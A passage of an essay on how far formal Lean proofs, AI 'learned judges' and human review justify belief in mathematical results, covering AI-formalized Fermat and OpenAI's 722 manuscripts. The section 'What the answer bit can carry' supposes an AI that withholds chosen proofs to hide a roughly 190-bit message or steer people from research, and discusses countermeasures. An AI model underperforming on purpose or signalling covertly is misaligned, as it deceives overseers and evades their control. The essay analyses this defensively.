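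The drawback is that 80 correct submissions are left without a proof. They are among the 872 that the hybrid leaves undecided, so about 9% of those are correct, compared with about 1% of the 770 that the judge rejects in the first case. A rejection by the judge is therefore stronger evidence that a submission is wrong than an undecided result from the hybrid. The judge could also assess the 872 undecided submissions. If its mistakes are unrelated to the hybrid's, it would accept 76 of the 80 correct ones and about 40 of the wrong ones, so roughly two thirds of these extra acceptances would be right. They are useful as long as they are labelled differently from the proved ones.

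When few submissions are correct, most of what even a good judge accepts can be wrong. Anthropic, in its announcement of a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, recalls that a German prize for a proof drew 621 incorrect attempts in its first year, 1908. The judge in the first row would have accepted about 31 of these and no correct proofs, since nobody had one until the 1990s.

### Where a false acceptance comes from

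If a hybrid accepts a false claim, at least one of a few things has gone wrong. Either the formal statement differs from the claim, or the axioms allow proofs of false statements, or the kernel has accepted something that is not a proof. Had none of these happened, the claim would be true. Call their chances t, x and k, and count failures of the compiler and hardware under k. The chance of a false acceptance is then at most

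t + x + k.

The bound holds even if the failures aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. If, again with invented numbers, t is 0.8%, x is 0.001% and k is 0.01%, the bound is 0.811%. Running a second kernel could lower it by at most 0.01 percentage points, while reading the formal statement carefully could lower it by up to 0.8.

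This bound limits false acceptances as a share of all submissions, but a reader usually wants to know their share of acceptances. The hybrid's 8 false acceptances are 0.8% of the 1,000 submissions but 6% of the 128 acceptances. The bound on the second figure is t + x + k divided by the share of submissions that the hybrid accepts.

The gap between the two figures grows when most submissions are wrong. Suppose an AI adds 9,000 wrong submissions, and the hybrid still mistranslates 1% of wrong ones into something provable. It now accepts 98 wrong submissions along with the 120 correct ones, so only 55% of its acceptances are right, although the bound is still about 1%. The hybrid rejects false claims that it translates faithfully, so mistranslated claims make up a larger share of acceptances than of submissions. A person who relies on a hybrid therefore needs to know how many submissions it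 received.

The value of k is also not fixed when the author is hostile. If the author has found a bug in the kernel, as with the Collatz "disproof", the chance that the kernel accepts a submission written to exploit it is close to 1.

An acceptance may also depend on an assumption stated in the theorem. In 2026 ChatGPT produced a counterexample that settled a question of the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a post on the Xena blog by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes what happened next. The company Logical Intelligence formalized the whole paper in Lean within days. But the argument used a deep theorem of number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages, and the formalization assumed that theorem instead of proving it. Lean's acceptance entitled people to believe that the theorem implies the counterexample,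 but they had to rely on the literature for the theorem itself. A month later an OpenAI employee steered ChatGPT to a formal proof without the assumption, which took 1.2 million lines.

### Certificates and testimony

A person who has a certificate can check it, but a person who hears a verdict has to decide whether to believe whoever gave it. Probabilities don't capture this difference between the two kinds of checker. Philosophers of mathematics have studied a similar difference in a debate about proofs that use chance.

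A standard example of strong evidence that isn't accepted as proof is a test for prime numbers. If a large odd number is not prime, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers one could pick for the test will show that it isn't. The chance that 20 picked at random will all fail to show this is less than one in a trillion, which is smaller than the chance of an error in many long published proofs. Mathematicians still don't count passing the test as a proof that a number is prime. The philosopher Don Fallis argued that they have no good reason to refuse it while accepting proofs that are incomplete, very long or partly carried out by computer.

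*Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran 2009) defends the mathematicians. A proof is *transferable* if an expert can become convinced of the theorem from the proof and their existing knowledge, without trusting the author. The list of 20 numbers is not transferable. A reader can redo the calculations but can't tell from the list whether the author picked the numbers at random or tried thousands and kept the 20 that gave the desired result. How the author found the proof makes no difference when the proof is an ordinary one.

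Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, disagrees, arguing that such arguments are transferable under any suitable definition. A reader can, after all, pick 20 fresh numbers and repeat the test. Fallis also replied, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, where he grants that his earlier argument had a gap because it considered only what proofs do for individual mathematicians.

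A learned judge's verdict has the weakness that Easwaran describes, since its value as evidence depends on how many drafts the author tried first. A Lean proof doesn't have this weakness, because a reader can accept it without knowing how many attempts came before it. Jackson's remedy, in which the reader reruns the test with their own random picks, works less well for a learned judge than for the prime test. The prime test rarely errs on any number, because its errors depend only on the reader's random picks, whereas rerunning a judge doesn't remove its blind spots.

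Transferability may be too strict a standard for ordinary mathematics. Mathematicians accept many papers that contain real mistakes, because experts could repair the mistakes without much new mathematics. But a careful reader can't be convinced by the text of such a paper alone. The M-Phi blog post *Deductive proofs* (2012) connects transferability with the idea that a deductive proof has a "built-in opponent", someone who will not grant a step unless it is forced. A kernel applies that standard mechanically to every line of a formal proof, so the reader is left with nothing to repair.

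### A proof that nobody reads

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a hard case for this view, since nobody will read its 13 million lines. Claude wrote it over eleven days in August 2026. According to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. Claude's agents divided the work into theorems, called cards, on a platform named Prove2Me, and proved each card by assuming the cards it depended on.

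On the evening of August 17 the platform marked the final card "Proved". It had checked each card separately, so two cards could have relied on each other and both passed without either having a proof. A Claude agent advised the project's readers to say "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems, and a day later built them as one Lean project that fails unless the final theorem rests on exactly Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator then confirmed the statement and ran the whole proof through the kernel again. The second kernel, nanoda, slightly modified to run faster, also accepted everything.

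Claude's agents also worked as learned judges during the run, checking whether a statement was true before others tried to prove it. One agent passed a false lemma, and another then found a counterexample. Such mistakes could waste time but could not put a false lemma into the proof, since the kernel would reject any attempt to prove it. An odd definition among the thousands that Claude made up along the way also could not change what the final theorem states, because the theorem uses only concepts from Mathlib.

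This protection covers only the final theorem. Along the way, Claude proved restricted versions of famous results by Mazur, Ribet and others, just strong enough for the argument. The project's documentation warns that none of them "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". Someone who saw Ribet's name on an accepted theorem and assumed it was his full result would believe more than Lean checked.

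Running the checks requires a more powerful computer than a laptop. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard recalls that his own machine ran out of memory, and that he told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In an earlier post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reports that the proof compiled on that machine and passed comparator, though compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib.

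Buzzard therefore has the evidence himself, at least if the borrowed machine reported the result correctly. Almost everyone else has only his word and Anthropic's, so for them the acceptance is testimony, as a learned judge's verdict would be. But anyone who can rent a large computer can run the check themselves instead.

The acceptance also barely raised anyone's confidence in the theorem. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the published proof was right, so even a perfect acceptance could raise his confidence by only a tenth of a percentage point. He writes that most number theorists were 100% sure. Wiles had presented the proof in 1993, a reviewer found a gap two months into the checking, and the repair took a year. Mathematicians then had three decades to read the proof. Buzzard did learn from the project how much AI can now formalize.

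A smaller case from July shows how well transferability can work. A colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page counterexample, found by an AI, to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck about algebraic objects called group schemes. Buzzard refused to read AI-written mathematics in ordinary language and asked for a Lean version. A 1,076-line file arrived four hours later. He looked through it for harmful code, confirmed that the statement used only Mathlib's concepts and claimed what it should, and compiled the file on his laptop. This took under five minutes, and he then knew the counterexample was right without having followed the argument.

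### Proof as a social process

People have long disputed whether such knowledge is enough. In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that formal verification of programs would never play the role that proofs play in mathematics. In their account, mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to one another, simplified it and used the result, not because a chain of symbols exists. Koenig (2014), in *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*, recalls their observation that very few of the hundreds of thousands of theorems published each year ever receive this treatment. Nobody would give it to a long, dull verification of a program. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis added that real programs keep changing and have complicated specifications.

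An earlier version of the paper, by DeMillo and colleagues, opens with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser: if someone proposes a precise definition to replace a vague intuition, how will they show that the two are the same? This problem of faithfulness remains unsolved.

Some practitioners welcomed the argument. Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, wrote to the journal that the paper had explained why he should not look for formal proofs of his company's programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected in a letter of his own. Looking back in *Letter to the Editor*, he credits the paper with excellent observations but thinks it presented a false choice between sensible engineers who ignore verification and naive enthusiasts who expect everything from it. Others replied that both mathematics and programming would eventually combine formal checks with the usual discussion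 among colleagues.

Later events have contradicted De Millo and his co-authors on what is practical. They cited Bertrand Russell's attempt to reduce mathematics to logic, which filled three volumes and hardly got beyond arithmetic. Claude needed eleven days for a theorem whose published proof is 129 pages long and builds on a large literature.

Their point about change has held up better. When Anthropic's project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching Mathlib, 26% of the proof files changed and 5,672 of them needed individual repair. Staying on the old version would avoid this work but miss the kernel fixes in newer releases.

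De Millo and his co-authors were also right that nobody would read the proofs. The documentation for the Fermat proof states that the work "has not been refereed as mathematics". People can still have good reason to believe the theorem, because the scrutiny that each proof used to need can go to the kernel, which thousands of proofs share. People have read Lean's kernel, tried to break it, written alternative kernels and published the results, which is very close to what De Millo's paper describes mathematicians doing with an important proof.

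Formal statements need the same attention and don't always get it. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Mathlib lacks many of the groups on the list, so the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard has not yet met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

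An accepted proof is good evidence against some mistakes in the definitions. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no proof would exist. But acceptance is no evidence against a definition so loose that it covers groups that don't belong, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove. Somebody will have to read those 5,600 lines to check for that kind of mistake.

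Mathematicians can't verify every result they use, so they rely on authors they know and journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes how formal proofs reduce this reliance, because people can build on a checked result wherever it appeared. In the same article, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that publication in a journal also depends on whether a result is interesting. Lean's acceptance doesn't show this, since Lean will also certify trivial results, such as that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

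Lance Fortnow, in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), observes that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form others can follow. Tristan Buckmaster published three results on the equations of fluid flow with Lean proofs and held back another until Lean had checked it. The Lean proof settles whether the theorem holds, but the explanation comes later. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warn that doing it hastily would probably cause lasting damage.

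### What the answer bit can carry

Suppose now that the author of the proof is an AI with aims of its own, and that people see only a one-bit answer. An oracle that answers "yes" or "no" can pick either word whatever the truth is. A kernel's answer is different because the proof determines it, and anyone with the proof can compute it again. The next table assumes that a person wrote the formal statement and that the axioms and kernel are sound:

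| Source of the answer | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| An oracle that only answers | "Yes" or "no" | "Yes" or "no" |
| An AI whose proof goes to a kernel | "Accept" or no proof | No proof |
| An AI asked for a proof or a refutation | "Accept" or neither | "Refuted" or neither |

In the second row, only "accept" is protected, because the AI can withhold a proof of a true claim and the user can't tell this apart from a failure to find one.

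Withholding proofs gives the AI more influence than it may seem. In the invented example, the hybrid left 80 of the 200 correct submissions unproved. An AI that could prove all 200 might choose which 80 to leave out, and it would have about 2<sup>190</sup> ways to do so. The pattern of acceptances could then carry a message of up to 190 bits, or about 24 characters of text, whereas the designers of a low-bandwidth oracle may worry about ten bits. Only a reader who knows the code could understand such a message, but the AI doesn't need such a reader to steer people away from a line of research by proving nothing in it.

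Asking for a refutation when there is no proof, as in the last row, makes it easier to notice when an AI hasn't answered. For the engineer's circuits, one of the two certificates always exists, so if the AI returns neither, the engineer knows that it failed or refused and will not mistake this for a "no". The method is weaker for mathematics in general, because some statements have neither a proof nor a refutation from the usual axioms. Users can also give the same claim to AI systems from several makers and to people. A single valid proof from anyone is enough, so an AI can keep a true claim unproved only if everyone else also fails to prove it.

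A proof can carry far more than one bit of information, and it may contain code, which is why Buzzard opens AI-written proofs in a sandbox. The arrangement described on LessWrong limits the answer to one bit by deleting the proof once the kernel has answered. Other people then can't check the proof and must again rely on whoever ran the computer to report the kernel's answer truthfully. One compromise is to send the proof to several computers that different people control, each with its own kernel, and to delete it only after all of them have answered.

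### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was including Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that the results fell into 372 groups.

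Suppose the model had produced correct proofs for 372 of 4,000 problems and flawed proofs for the rest. A learned judge that accepted 95% of the correct proofs and 5% of the flawed ones would accept about 353 correct proofs and 181 flawed ones, so about a third of the proofs it accepted would be flawed. If the formal statements correctly expressed the problems, a sound kernel would accept none of the flawed proofs.

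Reports differ on how many of the manuscripts had Lean proofs. Two days after the release, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), a French news article, put the number verified in Lean at 162, or 22%. In November Buzzard wrote that about 45% came with "some Lean code". OpenAI's later additions may explain part of the difference, but a manuscript can also come with Lean code that does not verify its main theorem. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. Manuscript 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls impressive. It is not the conjecture, and OpenAI had never claimed that it was.

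The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had been checked in Lean. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

That is only weak evidence, because the withdrawals all came from one mistake and most of the collection had no Lean code. A mistake in a randomly chosen manuscript would have had at least a 55% chance of being in one without Lean code. The better reason to trust the formalized results is that the kernel rejects a proof at the step where a wrong sign matters, and also rejects any later proof that imports the result. The two dependent manuscripts had relied on the first one's result without checking it.

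OpenAI warned in the notes accompanying the collection that results without a formal proof may contain errors and that the degree of checking varies (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). A reader of any one manuscript needs more detail than this. For a manuscript with Lean code, Buzzard first compares the formal statement with the paper's main theorem, then compiles the code. In November, nobody had yet done all the necessary tests for many of the manuscripts, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. Until someone does these tests for a manuscript, the fact that it comes with Lean code doesn't entitle a reader to believe that Lean accepted its main theorem.

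The distinction came up again on December 4, when OpenAI released six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also matches the standard sphere smoothly, so one exception refutes it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one exception. The papers also state that there are infinitely many, but readers still have to rely on the manuscripts for that stronger result.
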